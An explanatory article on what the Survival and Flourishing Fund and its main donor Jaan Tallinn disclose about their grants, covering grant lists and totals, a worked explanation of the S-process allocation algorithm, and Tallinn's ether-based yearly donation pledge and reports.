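# What the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Jaan Tallinn disclose about their grants

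## The fund, its main donor and what each of them publishes

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) collects applications from organisations that want to improve humanity's long-term prospects, recruits outside evaluators to assess them, and advises one or more wealthy donors on what to give. Most of the organisations on its lists work on existential risk, the chance that some event kills everyone or permanently ruins the future, and most of those work on the danger from advanced AI. Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who co-founded Skype, has been the main donor since 2019.

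The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) describes itself as a "virtual fund" and as a website for organising applications. It is not an endowment, though it began with some money of its own. In 2019 the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a charity that supports university researchers in the field, granted it about $2 million that BERI had received from Tallinn. SFF keeps a donor-advised fund at the Silicon Valley Community Foundation. With this kind of account, the donor gives money to a public charity and advises on where it should go, and the charity makes the grants. Every grant in the 2019 lists came from that account. From 2020 Tallinn and the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Jed McCaleb are also listed as donors, and the 2024 and 2025 rounds allocated only Tallinn's money. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, joined him as a donor for the main 2026 round.

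The money belongs to the donors, so SFF's advance estimates of a round's size are not binding. SFF forecast $10–20 million for 2025, and the result was $34.92 million. For the 2026 main round, it forecast $14–28 million, and the result was $63.64 million.

Andrew Critch, a mathematician and AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, established SFF with Tallinn's support. He had earlier co-founded BERI. A separate organisation, Survival and Flourishing Corp (SFC), now does much of the daily work. Ethan Ashkie has led it since 2023. SFC builds the software that the evaluators use, runs operations for the rounds, and handles payment for some grants. These include grants from the Initiative Committee, a small group that makes grants without waiting for applications.

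### Jaan Tallinn

Tallinn co-founded the file-sharing service Kazaa, used similar technology to help build Skype, and invested the proceeds in start-ups. One was DeepMind, the London AI company that Google later bought. *He's worried A.I. may destroy humanity* (Kahn, 2020) traces his fear of superhuman AI to that investment. He later co-founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, England, and the Future of Life Institute in Cambridge, Massachusetts. In 2020 he told Kahn that he kept most of his wealth in cryptocurrency; a business magazine had put his total wealth at $900 million the year before. Early in 2021, Dario Amodei approached him for money for a new AI company, Anthropic, according to *Как Anthropic сделала одного из своих первых инвесторов миллиардером* ("How Anthropic made one of its first investors a billionaire"; Forbes.kz, 2026). Tallinn led the company's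 first large funding round, of $124 million. *Anthropic Investor Jaan Tallinn Warns AI Could Cause Human Extinction Within Years* (Faisal, 2026) puts the reported value of his stake at about $18 billion, but it comes from a minor outlet and doesn't explain how the figure was calculated. Despite his stake, Tallinn told the BBC in December 2026 that the process of using AI to build more capable AI "needs to stop", though he would let people go on using current models (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic backer Tallinn on AI training*).

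### One grant from application to payment

AI Lab Watch, which grades AI companies on their safety practices, received a grant in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 round. The fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* gives the grant amounts, and its instructions for 2026 describe the procedure.

Applications first go to the Speculators, trusted people whom Tallinn or an SFF adviser has chosen. Any Speculator can approve a fast Speculation Grant before the round begins. AI Lab Watch got $170,000 this way. Under SFF's 2026 rules, only applications with a Speculation Grant are guaranteed a place in the round, and over 95% of the applications evaluated in past rounds had one. Applicants can't infer much about their odds from that percentage, because it excludes applications that never reached evaluation.

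The Recommenders then evaluate the applications. SFF and the Funder, the donor whose money the round allocates, draw up a list of candidates for this role, and SFF invites them. Twelve served in 2025; nine let SFF publish their names and three stayed anonymous. They must at least skim every application that holds a Speculation Grant, but they need not evaluate each one in full. They can also bring in applications without such a grant, but rarely do. The Recommenders express their judgements as numbers, the Funder states how far he trusts each of them, and a procedure called the S-process turns both into sums of money. Tallinn, as Funder, could then adjust the results. For AI Lab Watch the final recommendation was $371,000. The $170,000 already awarded counted towards it, which left $201,000 to pay.

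That money went to AI Lab Watch's fiscal sponsor, Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind the discussion forum LessWrong, so SFF's list names Lightcone as the "receiving charity". A fiscal sponsor is a charity that hosts a project, takes legal responsibility for the money and spends it on the project. SFF requires non-profit applicants to have either charitable status or a fiscal sponsor. Companies can apply for a grant or an investment without one.

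Anyone adding up the lists has to distinguish the project from the receiving charity, because a ranking by receiving charity would make charities that sponsor other people's projects look far richer than they are. Lightcone received a recommendation of $1,311,000 for its own work in the same round, and it also received money for several independent researchers. BERI is the receiving charity in seven rows of the 2026 main round, but only one is for its general budget.

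The whole process takes six to eight months. In 2026, applications closed on April 22, and SFF planned to announce the main round in September and expected the money to arrive before the end of the year. Speculation Grants arrive faster, usually within a month of approval. SFF warns that Tallinn may not complete some of the recommended 2025 grants if the logistics prove too difficult, and that sponsors and purposes may change after publication.

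### How much money

In February 2026 SFF listed a total of about $152 million since 2019 on its homepage, broken down by year, according to a copy kept in Longterm Wiki's *Survival and Flourishing Fund*. SFF also publishes a figure for each round, and most of these are collected in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements*, so readers can check the two sets of figures against each other.

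| Year | Homepage, $ million | Sum of announced rounds, $ million |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 2 | 2.0 |
| 2020 | 5 | 5.4 |
| 2021 | 20 | 19.4 |
| 2022 | 16 | 18.1 |
| 2023 | 33 | 42.3 |
| 2024 | 41 | 24.0 |
| 2025 | 35 | 34.9 |

They agree well in most years. The 2023 gap arises because SFF's announcement included, at Tallinn's request, $9.62 million from a separate programme, Lightspeed Grants. Without it, the rounds come to $32.7 million. The 2024 gap is larger, about $17 million, and in the opposite direction. The Initiative Committee started work outside the rounds that year, and its grants probably make up much of the difference. The $2 million gap in 2022 has no obvious cause.

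SFF has since announced the $63.64 million for the 2026 main round, which would bring the total to roughly $216 million. Part of this sum is Matching Pledges, which Tallinn pays only as an organisation raises donations elsewhere, so the amount paid may be lower. SFF also planned three smaller rounds for late 2026, on climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement, at $2–4 million each, which would add to the total.

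### What a grant rationale would add

SFF rarely publishes grant rationales, which explain why a funder made a particular grant, including what the evaluators expected the money to achieve, what they doubted, and why they chose that amount.

Such explanations are of most practical use to other donors, whom SFF actively seeks. After the 2025 round, it published *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025), a list for other donors of recommendations beyond what Tallinn was going to fund. The same round included $8.83 million in Matching Pledges to 29 organisations, all of which had to persuade outsiders to donate. The list shows outsiders which projects the process favoured, but not whether they would agree with the reasons. A large sum doesn't imply wide agreement either. SFF says its system tends to fund what at least one Recommender is excited about, so the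 support of one of the twelve Recommenders can be enough.

Applicants cannot learn from the record how to write a better application. The Center for Applied Rationality, which teaches reasoning skills, received a recommendation of $1,207,000 in the first round of 2021 and one of $5,000 in 2026, both for general support. Perhaps the centre needed less or asked for less, or the new Recommenders thought less of it. SFF does warn applicants that the Recommenders change from round to round and may hold different opinions.

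Researchers who study philanthropy want reasons for another purpose, to check whether a grant did what the funder expected, which they can't do from a dollar amount alone. They would also want to know how SFF handled conflicts of interest. In the first round of 2021, $898,000 of Tallinn's money went to support Critch's own research at Berkeley, and the entry has no place to record who argued for the grant or who stood aside. AI Lab Watch grades Anthropic, in which its donor holds a very large stake. Neither fact is evidence of anything improper, and paying someone to criticise a company you partly own suggests, if anything, the opposite. But a few sentences of explanation would answer questions that the lists leave open.

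Here is the AI Lab Watch entry in SFF's cumulative list, with the column headings on the left:

| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Round | SFF-2025 |
| Source | Jaan Tallinn |
| Organization | AI Lab Watch |
| Amount | $371,000 |
| Receiving Charity | Lightcone Infrastructure, Inc. |
| Purpose | General support of AI Lab Watch |

The last line specifies how the money may be used, rather than why it was given. "General support" lets the organisation spend the money on any of its work, and the words after "of" identify the sponsored project the money is for. Nearly every row follows this form. A handful of the 2026 entries are more specific, and several of those are for companies. For example, the grant to Apollo Research, a public benefit corporation, is for "AI scheming and governance work". The extra detail is probably there because US charity law requires charitable money given to a business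 to have a charitable purpose. Even these entries don't explain why the work was funded.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund says little about its reasons for grants, partly because it promises applicants confidentiality. Unless an applicant agrees to wider sharing, the fund promises to share the applicant's materials, and its evaluations of them, only with its evaluators, its affiliates and other potential funders. Each Recommender may publish his or her own inputs to the process, provided that this respects applicants' privacy and the anonymity of colleagues who asked for it. In practice, the public learns the reasons for a grant mainly when a Recommender writes about it.

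### The four kinds of source

| Source | Author | Frequency | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process descriptions | SFF | Revised for each round | Eligibility, timetable, budgets, how the S-process sets amounts |
| Grant lists | SFF | After each round: usually two a year to 2023, then one main round a year plus occasional special rounds | Donor, organisation, amount, receiving charity, purpose; names of Recommenders who agree to publication |
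| Yearly reports | Jaan Tallinn | Each April or May for the year before, covering 2020 to 2024 | Total donations, measured against a public pledge |
| Recommenders' posts | Individual evaluators | Irregular and voluntary | How a round felt from inside; sometimes reasons for particular grants |

The dates of Tallinn's reports come from *Jaan Tallinn's Philanthropic Pledge*, the post in which he committed to minimum yearly donations. His totals and SFF's measure different things. *Jaan Tallinn's 2024 Philanthropy Overview* (Tallinn, 2025) reports $51 million in "endpoint grants" for 2024, his term for donations that have reached an organisation doing the work and not an intermediary. SFF's homepage gives a total of $41 million for that year. Tallinn's figure covers all his giving, whether or not it went through SFF, and the two sources may also assign slow payments to different years. Subtracting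 SFF's total from his therefore gives only a rough idea of what he gave outside SFF.

The Recommenders' posts are the best source of reasons for the grants, but also the least representative. They are written by Recommenders who enjoy explaining themselves in public, and each can explain only their own numbers, which the S-process then combines with everyone else's.

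## 2019 to 2020: how the S-process turns judgements into grant amounts

SFF has used the S-process since at least the last quarter of 2019, when six Recommenders advised two Funders, Tallinn and SFF itself. The "S" stands for "Simulation". The first rounds ran on a spreadsheet, which has since become an app, but SFF still describes the method in much the same words.

### The rounds of 2019 and 2020

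The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2019-Q4 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2019) names five of the six Recommenders: Alex Flint, Alex Zhu, Andrew Critch, Eric Rogstad and Oliver Habryka. Critch had founded SFF, so he was both organiser and Recommender. Habryka, who now heads Lightcone Infrastructure, built much of the S-process system.

The 2019 grant list has 29 rows, covers 20 organisations and adds up to $2.01 million. Tallinn was already a Funder in his own right and gave $1.09 million. SFF's donor-advised fund gave the other $920,000.

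Both Funders drew on the same six Recommenders, but their grant amounts differed considerably. The Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters, which studies how to produce food after a global catastrophe, got $130,000 from Tallinn and $10,000 from SFF. The Center for Applied Rationality got $50,000 from Tallinn and $150,000 from SFF. The Funders may have trusted different Recommenders, or they may have changed the amounts by hand at the end, as the rules allowed, but the list doesn't show which.

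Jed McCaleb joined them in the first half of 2020, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2020-H1 S-process recommendations announcement*. The same three Funders took part in the second half, again with six Recommenders, but this time only Habryka and Rogstad let SFF publish their names. SFF's *SFF-2020-H2 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2020) lists about $3.6 million for 21 organisations. The two largest sums, both from Tallinn, were $779,000 for the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley and $543,000 for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest groups working on AI risk.

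SFF's grants in that round add up to exactly $650,000 and McCaleb's to $250,000, which suggests that each set a budget and used the spreadsheet to divide it. Every amount in the 2019 list is a multiple of $10,000, and every amount in the later list is a multiple of $1,000. That would fit a procedure that allocates money in fixed increments, though rounding would produce the same pattern.

The 2019-Q4 and late-2020 lists may be incomplete because any Recommender could veto the group's endorsement of a grant. The Funder could still make the grant, but SFF would leave it off the round's list. SFF promised to show its own grants on its homepage regardless, but made no such promise for Tallinn's or McCaleb's. Neither announcement includes any Recommender's scores, the Funders' weights, the names of rejected applicants or a reason for any grant.

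### A curve for each applicant

Suppose a small research group applies for money. The first $50,000 would let it keep its only full-time researcher, the next $50,000 would let it hire an assistant, and it would have no use for more than $400,000. A Recommender expresses this as a marginal utility function, a curve that starts high and falls, showing the value of the next dollar for each amount the group might already have received.

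SFF's announcements mention these functions without explaining what a Recommender types in. Someone with past experience of the process filled the gap from memory in a reply under a forum post, *The Survival and Flourishing Fund grant applications open*. In that account a Recommender chose the value of the first dollar and the amount at which a further dollar would be worth nothing, and could also bend the line between those two points. Without a bend, the curve is a straight line:

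m(x) = v × (1 − x/L)

Here x is the money the applicant already has from the round, v is the value of the first dollar, and L is the amount at which another dollar is worth nothing. With v = 8 and L = $400,000, the next dollar is worth 8 at the start, 4 once the applicant has $200,000, and nothing at $400,000. The value of a whole grant is the area under the curve, so the first $200,000 is worth three times as much as the second.

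The bend is for applicants with a more definite need. A Recommender who thinks a group can use $150,000 and little more can keep the value close to v until about that point and then make it drop. But the software doesn't allow a curve to rise, so Recommenders can't accurately draw the value of some realistic projects. For example, a project that needs $200,000 to start at all gets no benefit from its first few thousand dollars and a great deal from the last few.

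In a 2026 conversation published by Austin Chen, who runs an incubator for software projects in the field, Habryka explained why SFF asks each Recommender for a curve instead of a single sum. Recommenders don't know in advance how much money they will have to allocate. Colleagues may also fund a Recommender's favourites first, which leaves that Recommender more to spend on lower-ranked choices. A single sum would be useless in either case, but a curve would still show how much to give.

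A Recommender working alone with a fixed budget would give each dollar to the applicant whose curve was highest at that moment. Because the curves never rise, this rule produces the largest total value by that Recommender's own numbers. At the end, the next dollar has roughly the same value for every applicant who has received something, and a lower value for everyone else. If the funded applicants' values differed, moving a dollar from one with a lower value to one with a higher value would increase the total.

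Each Recommender can score applicants in different units without affecting the grants. On a Recommender's turn, the money goes to the applicant for whom that Recommender values the next dollar most, and multiplying all of the Recommender's values by the same positive number doesn't change which applicant that is. A Recommender who scores from 0 to 1,000 therefore has no more influence than one who scores from 0 to 10. The forum reply called the process invariant under a "linear transformation", which is slightly too broad, because adding the same number to every value would move the points at which the curves reach zero.

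Because of this freedom, the algorithm does not measure how enthusiastic a Recommender is in absolute terms. It treats a Recommender who finds every applicant mediocre the same as one who finds them all superb, provided the proportions are equal. Any method that averages the Recommenders' curves, such as the Synthetic Mean Recommender SFF introduced in 2024, must first account for the difference in scales.

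### The Funder's curves and the order of turns

The Funder draws the same kind of curve for each Recommender. The horizontal axis shows how much money that Recommender has already directed, and the height shows how much the Funder values letting them direct the next dollar. For example, a Funder might greatly trust Alice to direct the first $500,000 but then prefer Bob, because Alice's best ideas are already funded. The Survival and Flourishing Fund says these curves determined the Recommenders' weights in 2019.

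The forum reply then describes a loop:

1. The Funder's curves select the Recommender whose next $1,000 the Funder values most.
2. That Recommender's curves select the applicant whose next $1,000 he or she values most.
3. The applicant's total goes up by $1,000 for everybody, and so does the amount that has passed through the Recommender.
4. The loop starts again and continues until the budget runs out.

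SFF's fullest official description of the algorithm, in its announcement for the second half of 2023, is that it works by "taking turns distributing funding recommendations from each Recommender in succession", with the Recommenders' curves setting the priorities (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2023). This broadly matches the loop, but it doesn't mention the $1,000 or explain how the Funder's trust affects the turns. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) went back to the older description, which leaves out the turns.

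The third step of the loop causes most of the system's odd behaviour. How much a Recommender values giving to an applicant depends on what the applicant has received from everyone, so once a colleague has funded your favourite, your own money goes to your next choice. Your final allocation may then look odd, with many organisations you rank fifth or sixth.

SFF says the S-process simulates "counterfactual delegation scenarios". Delegation means letting a Recommender direct some of the money, and a counterfactual scenario is one that hasn't happened, such as giving Alice twice as much. The curves cover every such case, so the software can calculate the grants for any budget and any degree of trust without asking the Recommenders again. Habryka told Chen that the Funder can see what an additional million dollars would buy before deciding whether to give it. The Recommenders use the simulation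 too. In 2023 they looked at the results, voted on which disagreements to discuss, and revised their curves until the last meeting.

### A worked example

An invented round has a budget of $60,000, given out $10,000 at a time. Rana and Tom are the Recommenders, and the applicants are Atlas, Beacon and Cedar. Rana is very keen on Atlas and Tom is keen on Beacon, but each sees no value in the other's favourite. Both moderately like Cedar. The Funder trusts Rana slightly more than Tom. All the curves are straight lines.

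| Curve | Value of first dollar | Reaches zero at |
|---|---|---|
| Rana for Atlas | 11 | $55,000 |
| Rana for Cedar | 6 | $60,000 |
| Tom for Beacon | 9 | $45,000 |
| Tom for Cedar | 6 | $60,000 |
| Funder for Rana | 10 | $50,000 |
| Funder for Tom | 9 | $45,000 |

Each $10,000 therefore lowers Cedar's value by 1, and lowers every other value in the table by 2. The round takes six steps:

| Step | Funder's values | Whose turn | That Recommender's values | $10,000 goes to |
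|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rana 10, Tom 9 | Rana | Atlas 11, Beacon 0, Cedar 6 | Atlas |
| 2 | Rana 8, Tom 9 | Tom | Atlas 0, Beacon 9, Cedar 6 | Beacon |
| 3 | Rana 8, Tom 7 | Rana | Atlas 9, Beacon 0, Cedar 6 | Atlas |
| 4 | Rana 6, Tom 7 | Tom | Atlas 0, Beacon 7, Cedar 6 | Beacon |
| 5 | Rana 6, Tom 5 | Rana | Atlas 7, Beacon 0, Cedar 6 | Atlas |
| 6 | Rana 4, Tom 5 | Tom | Atlas 0, Beacon 5, Cedar 6 | Cedar |

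Atlas ends up with $30,000, half the money, although Tom considers it worthless. Beacon gets $20,000. Cedar, the only applicant that both of them like, gets the least, at $10,000.

Rana might instead be less excited about Atlas and value its first dollar at 5.5 rather than 11. Her curve would still reach zero at $55,000, so each $10,000 would lower it by 1. The Funder's curves and the order of turns would stay the same.

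| Step | Whose turn | That Recommender's values | $10,000 goes to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rana | Atlas 5.5, Beacon 0, Cedar 6 | Cedar |
| 2 | Tom | Atlas 0, Beacon 9, Cedar 5 | Beacon |
| 3 | Rana | Atlas 5.5, Beacon 0, Cedar 5 | Atlas |
| 4 | Tom | Atlas 0, Beacon 7, Cedar 5 | Beacon |
| 5 | Rana | Atlas 4.5, Beacon 0, Cedar 5 | Cedar |
| 6 | Tom | Atlas 0, Beacon 5, Cedar 4 | Beacon |

Atlas drops to $10,000, while Cedar rises to $20,000 and Beacon to $30,000. Atlas had been at the top only because of Rana's excitement. Beacon gains even though nobody changed their mind about it. Rana now pays for Cedar, which makes Cedar's next dollar less valuable to Tom, so he spends his last turn on Beacon.

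The Survival and Flourishing Fund warned in its first announcement that the list does not represent the group's average opinion. The example also shows a limit to the rule that one excited Recommender can be enough. Since the units are arbitrary, "excited" can only mean that a Recommender prefers an applicant to the others in the round. Even if Rana had a low opinion of all three applicants, Atlas would still get its $30,000.

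### Why not take the average?

Two kinds of averaging come to mind. The Funder could ask Rana and Tom how each would spend the whole $60,000 and then average their answers, or could average their curves and spend the money as a single Recommender with the resulting curves would. With the original numbers, the results are:

| Method | Atlas | Beacon | Cedar |
|---|---|---|---|
| S-process | $30,000 | $20,000 | $10,000 |
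| Rana alone | $40,000 | $0 | $20,000 |
| Tom alone | $0 | $30,000 | $30,000 |
| Average of their two allocations | $20,000 | $15,000 | $25,000 |
| Allocation from averaged curves | $20,000 | $10,000 | $30,000 |

Both kinds of averaging put Cedar first, and the S-process puts it last. Cedar also does worse under the S-process than it would if either Recommender decided all the grants alone. This is because each Recommender has only $30,000 to direct, little more than enough to fund a first choice, and neither ranks Cedar first.

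If Tom multiplied all his numbers by ten, his numbers would dominate the average of the curves. Beacon and Cedar would get $30,000 each and Atlas nothing, as if he had decided alone. The S-process result would not change. Averaging the curves would therefore require a rule for putting them on a common scale, and the Recommenders would have a reason to exploit that rule. Averaging the two finished allocations avoids this problem but double-counts, because Rana and Tom each set aside money for Cedar without knowing that the other would too.

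Whether Cedar should win is a harder question. The case for the S-process is strongest when Recommenders know about different things. If Tom gave Atlas a zero because he doesn't understand its field, his zero contains little information, and averaging would put Atlas at a disadvantage for being obscure. Averaging is easiest to defend when Tom has looked closely and found something wrong. His curve can't go below zero, so the algorithm treats "useless" and "dangerous" alike, and Rana's money goes to Atlas in either case. The veto of 2019 and 2020 would have let Tom withhold the group's endorsement but not stop the grant. To stop it, he could only argue with Rana or persuade the Funder.

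### Leaving a popular applicant to someone else

A Recommender who expects a colleague to fund an organisation they both favour may be tempted to hide their own interest in it and spend the money elsewhere. This can work in the second version of the example, in which Rana is less excited about Atlas. If Rana enters zero for Cedar although she really likes it, she spends all three of her turns on Atlas, and Tom gives Cedar his last $10,000 because he sees that it has nothing.

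The table below shows the total each person gets from the grants, measured by that person's true values. Each $10,000 is counted at its value when it was allocated. Rana's and Tom's points are on separate scales, so only numbers in the same column can be compared.

| | Atlas | Beacon | Cedar | Value to Rana | Value to Tom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both honest | $10,000 | $30,000 | $20,000 | 16.5 | 32 |
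| Rana hides her support for Cedar | $30,000 | $20,000 | $10,000 | 19.5 | 22 |
| Both hide their support for Cedar | $30,000 | $30,000 | $0 | 13.5 | 21 |

Rana gains 3 points by hiding her support and Tom loses 10. If Tom hides his support too, Cedar gets nothing and both do worse than if they had been honest. The grants in the middle row are also identical to those in the first version of the example, where everyone was honest and Rana really was very excited about Atlas, so someone who saw only the final list couldn't tell which had happened.

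According to the forum reply, the S-process gives evaluators less incentive to be dishonest than other systems do. The comparison may be right, since exaggerating all one's scores achieves nothing, and Rana's trick works only if she correctly predicts Tom's curves and her own turn order. But the Recommenders discuss their evaluations and see simulated results during the round, which makes such predictions easier.

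In the conversation with Chen, Habryka answers that the Funder moves last. He described this problem, of people ranking an organisation low because they expect others to recommend it, and said that the Funder should take some responsibility for checking. A Funder who suspects Rana of this can lower the curve set for her, which sends less money through her. That is a deterrent only if the Funder reads the Recommenders' reasoning closely enough to notice. The contradiction is easy to spot if Rana's notes praise Cedar while her curve for it is flat at zero, but if she leaves the praise out of her notes, her zero looks like an honest opinion.

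Another answer is to change how people share the cost. In 2026 Habryka launched a separate funding platform, which he described in *Lightcone Commons* (Habryka, 2026). He says its basic process is the same as SFF's. When several evaluators want to fund the same project, they split the cost in proportion to the budgets they direct. For example, if two evaluators have equal budgets, and one would fund a project up to $100,000 and the other up to $150,000, each pays $50,000 of the first $100,000. The second evaluator pays the remaining $50,000 alone.

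Under this rule, an evaluator who ranks a popular project lower still pays a share of its cost, as long as the budget reaches that far down the list. If evaluators took turns instead, whoever reached the project first would pay more. But an evaluator who leaves the project off the list entirely pays nothing under either rule, so the platform also needs funders who check for such omissions.

### The Funder's freedom to depart from the result

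The S-process produces advice, and Funders could make final adjustments to the amounts in the 2019 and 2020 rounds. SFF's announcements up to 2024 contain the same provision. SFF also allows Funders to use what they learn in a round to make grants that the process did not endorse, and to talk to the Recommenders as much as they like outside the process. It presents this freedom as a feature, since Funders have less to fear from joining if they can always say no.

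The Funder can also choose the total. In the version Habryka described to Chen, they set it with a slider at the end. A Funder who planned to give $2 million can read the evaluations, find them weak, and give $200,000 or nothing. This helps explain why SFF's advance estimates of a round's size have been unreliable.

A Funder can decide on a grant outside the S-process, as Tallinn did in a later round. In the second half of 2023, the process recommended $223,000 for physicist Max Tegmark's research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, Tallinn had awarded the group $1 million on his own decision before the round finished. This grant replaced the recommendation, so the S-process did not affect how much the group received.

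That case is unusually easy to see because SFF published both numbers. Otherwise, the 2019 and 2020 lists give only the amounts after the Funders' final adjustments, so a reader can't tell how much, if anything, a Funder changed.

### What an outsider could rebuild

There is enough public information to write a program that behaves like the S-process, but not enough to be sure it would reproduce SFF's grants from the same inputs.

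| Part of the process | What is public | What one must infer |
|---|---|---|
| Recommenders' curves | One curve for each application; first value, zero point and optional bend in the early version | The formula for the bend |
| Funder's curves | The Funder specifies one for each Recommender, and they determine the weights | The actual curves, and how they translate into turns |
| Allocation | Recommenders take turns; $1,000 at a time in informal accounts | How the software breaks ties, and whether the step size has changed |
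| Shared favourites | Turn-taking at SFF; splitting by budget on Habryka's newer platform | Whether SFF's present software also splits by budget |
| Several Funders | Each has separate curves and separate grants | How two Funders divide the cost of an applicant they both support |
| Final adjustments | The Funder may make them | Which grants changed, and by how much |

Of these gaps, the rule for sharing costs matters more than the step size, which makes little difference when a round distributes millions of dollars. The rule can move a lot of money, because each dollar a Recommender saves on a project that other Recommenders also favour goes to a different project.

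Since 2019, SFF has allowed Recommenders to publish their own inputs, both initial and final. SFF accepts that this might help someone work out other people's inputs, and it discourages anyone from trying. One Recommender's complete set of curves would not be enough to recalculate a round, because the result also depends on everyone else's curves and on the Funder's.

Early on, a reader commenting under *The Survival and Flourishing Fund grant applications open* asked for a write-up of the S-process, preferably with code or pseudocode, so they could try something similar in their own project. Someone replied that there probably wasn't one and outlined the process from memory, warning that their memory or understanding might be wrong. The loop described above comes from that outline. Someone else later linked to a page about the S-process on SFF's website.

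SFF gave no worked example in its announcements for the 2019-Q4, late-2020, late-2023 or 2024 rounds, and in all four it said that the system is "still being developed for broader use". Habryka told Chen that by 2026 Critch had explained the process in several YouTube videos and SFF had a demo app that anyone could try. *Lightcone Commons* includes an interactive model of its own allocation rule. These come close to a worked example, since a person can enter numbers and see how the money is allocated. Chen still said in that conversation that he didn't quite understand how SFF's process worked, although he reckoned he was among the thousand people in the world most interested in funding processes.

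Habryka plans to make the newer platform's code open source within a few months of launch, so that others can run their own copy. The code would show how his version shares costs and breaks ties, though SFF's own software might still differ.

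## 2020 to 2026: Tallinn's donation pledge and yearly reports

The S-process divides the money Tallinn puts into a round, but he decides separately how much to give each year. In 2020 he announced a page explaining his policies as a donor, with "a concrete commitment for 2020-2024". He promised to give, in each of those five years, at least 20,000 times the year's lowest price of ether (ETH), the cryptocurrency of the Ethereum network. Every spring after that, he posted his total for the previous year, usually next to the minimum he had promised.

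### What the minimum price does to the obligation

The formula is short:

commitment for the year = 20,000 × lowest ETH price during that year

The formula uses ether only to set the amount and doesn't specify which currency he donates. He probably chose ether because he kept most of his wealth in cryptocurrency in 2020. Selling 20,000 ether at any time in the year, even at the lowest price, would raise enough to meet the pledge. A fixed amount of ether might not cover a pledge set in dollars or based on the average price. At the average price for 2022, for example, 20,000 ether were worth $39.6 million, and raising that sum at the year's low would have required selling about 45,000.

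The lowest price so far in a year can't rise as the year goes on, so Tallinn knew each January 1 the most he could owe for that year. Ether ended 2022 at about $1,196, which capped his 2023 commitment at about $23.9 million. The price never fell much below that level in 2023, and he owed $23.8 million. A rise in the price increases the obligation only if it lasts through a whole calendar year. Ether was worth far more during most of 2021 than at the start, but the early price set that year's commitment.

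The table compares the rule with one based on average prices. Metalcharts, a website of historical asset prices, lists the averages for 2021 and 2022 and the low for 2022. Its *Ethereum Price in 2023* gives the 2023 average.

| Year | Lowest price | Average price | 20,000 ETH at lowest price | 20,000 ETH at average price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $718.11 | $2,779 | $14.4 million | $55.6 million |
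| 2022 | $881.96 | $1,982 | $17.6 million | $39.6 million |
| 2023 | $1,190.03 | $1,795 | $23.8 million | $35.9 million |

Over the three years, the minimum-price rule required Tallinn to donate about $56 million, compared with $131 million if the rule had used average prices. The discount was largest in 2021, when the price moved most. Tallinn could have met that year's commitment by selling about 5,200 ether at the year's average price.

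"20,000 ether a year" overstates Tallinn's pledge, which was based on ether's minimum price each year. This cautious formula makes the pledge easier to keep through a crash like the one in 2022. It is less useful to organisations that want to plan ahead, because a fall in late December could still lower the year's minimum.

### The five reports

| Year | Lowest ETH price | Commitment | Endpoint grants | Overhead and software | Date of report |
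|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | roughly $100 | roughly $2 million | $4.3 million | – | April 27, 2021 |
| 2021 | $718.11 | $14.4 million | $22 million | – | April 28, 2022 |
| 2022 | $881.96 | $17.6 million | – | – | May 14, 2023 |
| 2023 | $1,190.03 | $23.8 million | $43.2 million | $0.8 million | May 20, 2024 |
| 2024 | $2,100.00 | $42 million | $51 million | $2.0 million | April 23, 2025 |

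The 2020 and 2022 rows contain estimates. Tallinn wrote in *Jaan Tallinn's 2020 Philanthropy Overview* that he had beaten his minimum "by about 2x", and the table's price and commitment for 2020 are derived from that statement. The 2022 price is the Metalcharts low. Tallinn's own figure may be higher, particularly if he used daily closing prices. His total for 2022 is missing from the table.

Tallinn met the commitment in each of the other four years, giving about $120 million in total. The formula required about $100 million over all five years. His margin was narrowest in 2024, when he gave 21% more than he had promised. By then the commitment was about 20 times as large as in 2020, although the formula had stayed the same.

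His giving varies more when measured against 20,000 ether at the average price. He gave about 40% of that amount in 2021 and more than 100% in 2023.

The last two reports treat overhead differently. The headline figure in *Jaan Tallinn's 2023 Philanthropy Overview* was $44 million, which included administration and software development; grants alone were $43.2 million. For 2024, Tallinn reported $51 million in grants and listed the $2.0 million of overhead separately. Grants alone therefore rose 18%, from $43.2 million to $51 million.

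The posts are only a few sentences long and don't explain what the money achieved. Readers occasionally add a little about results in the comments. Under the 2024 report, one thanked Tallinn for helping the AI Futures Project, which produced the forecast *AI 2027*, get started.

### What counts as an endpoint grant

Large donors often give through intermediaries, so the same dollar can appear in several organisations' accounts. SFF's starting money, for example, went from Tallinn to BERI, then to SFF, and then to the organisations doing the work. Tallinn counts only endpoint grants, so he counts this money once, whereas adding up all three transfers would count it three times.

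The definition also prevents him from meeting the pledge by moving money between accounts. If he put $50 million into a donor-advised fund in December and the fund made no grants until the next year, none of it would count towards that year's commitment. This is true even though he would no longer own the money, and a donor in the United States can usually claim the tax deduction when contributing to the fund.

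The 2021 total shows where the definition becomes harder to apply. It included $1.9 million for four bodies that give money to others, and Tallinn acknowledged that some of this probably shouldn't count:

- the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants for work on existential risk
- the Effective Altruism Infrastructure Fund, which supports groups that promote effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources
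- Impetus Grants, which funds research on ageing
- the Patient Philanthropy Fund, which invests donations so that it can spend them much later.

The first three might pass the money on within months, so counting it would mainly shift some grants into the wrong year. The Patient Philanthropy Fund could hold its share for decades. Tallinn left the question open because even without any of the $1.9 million, he would have given $20.1 million, well above the $14.4 million his pledge required.

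He also mentioned a "substantial charitable project" that he had left out of the 2021 figures. He wrote that he might report it retroactively in 2023 or 2024, and that this was likely if the price of ether held, because the S-process alone couldn't handle the amount he would then owe. At ether's average price for 2021, his commitment for the next year would have been $55.6 million, almost three times what SFF's rounds had recommended in 2021. Counting the project would have helped him meet that commitment.

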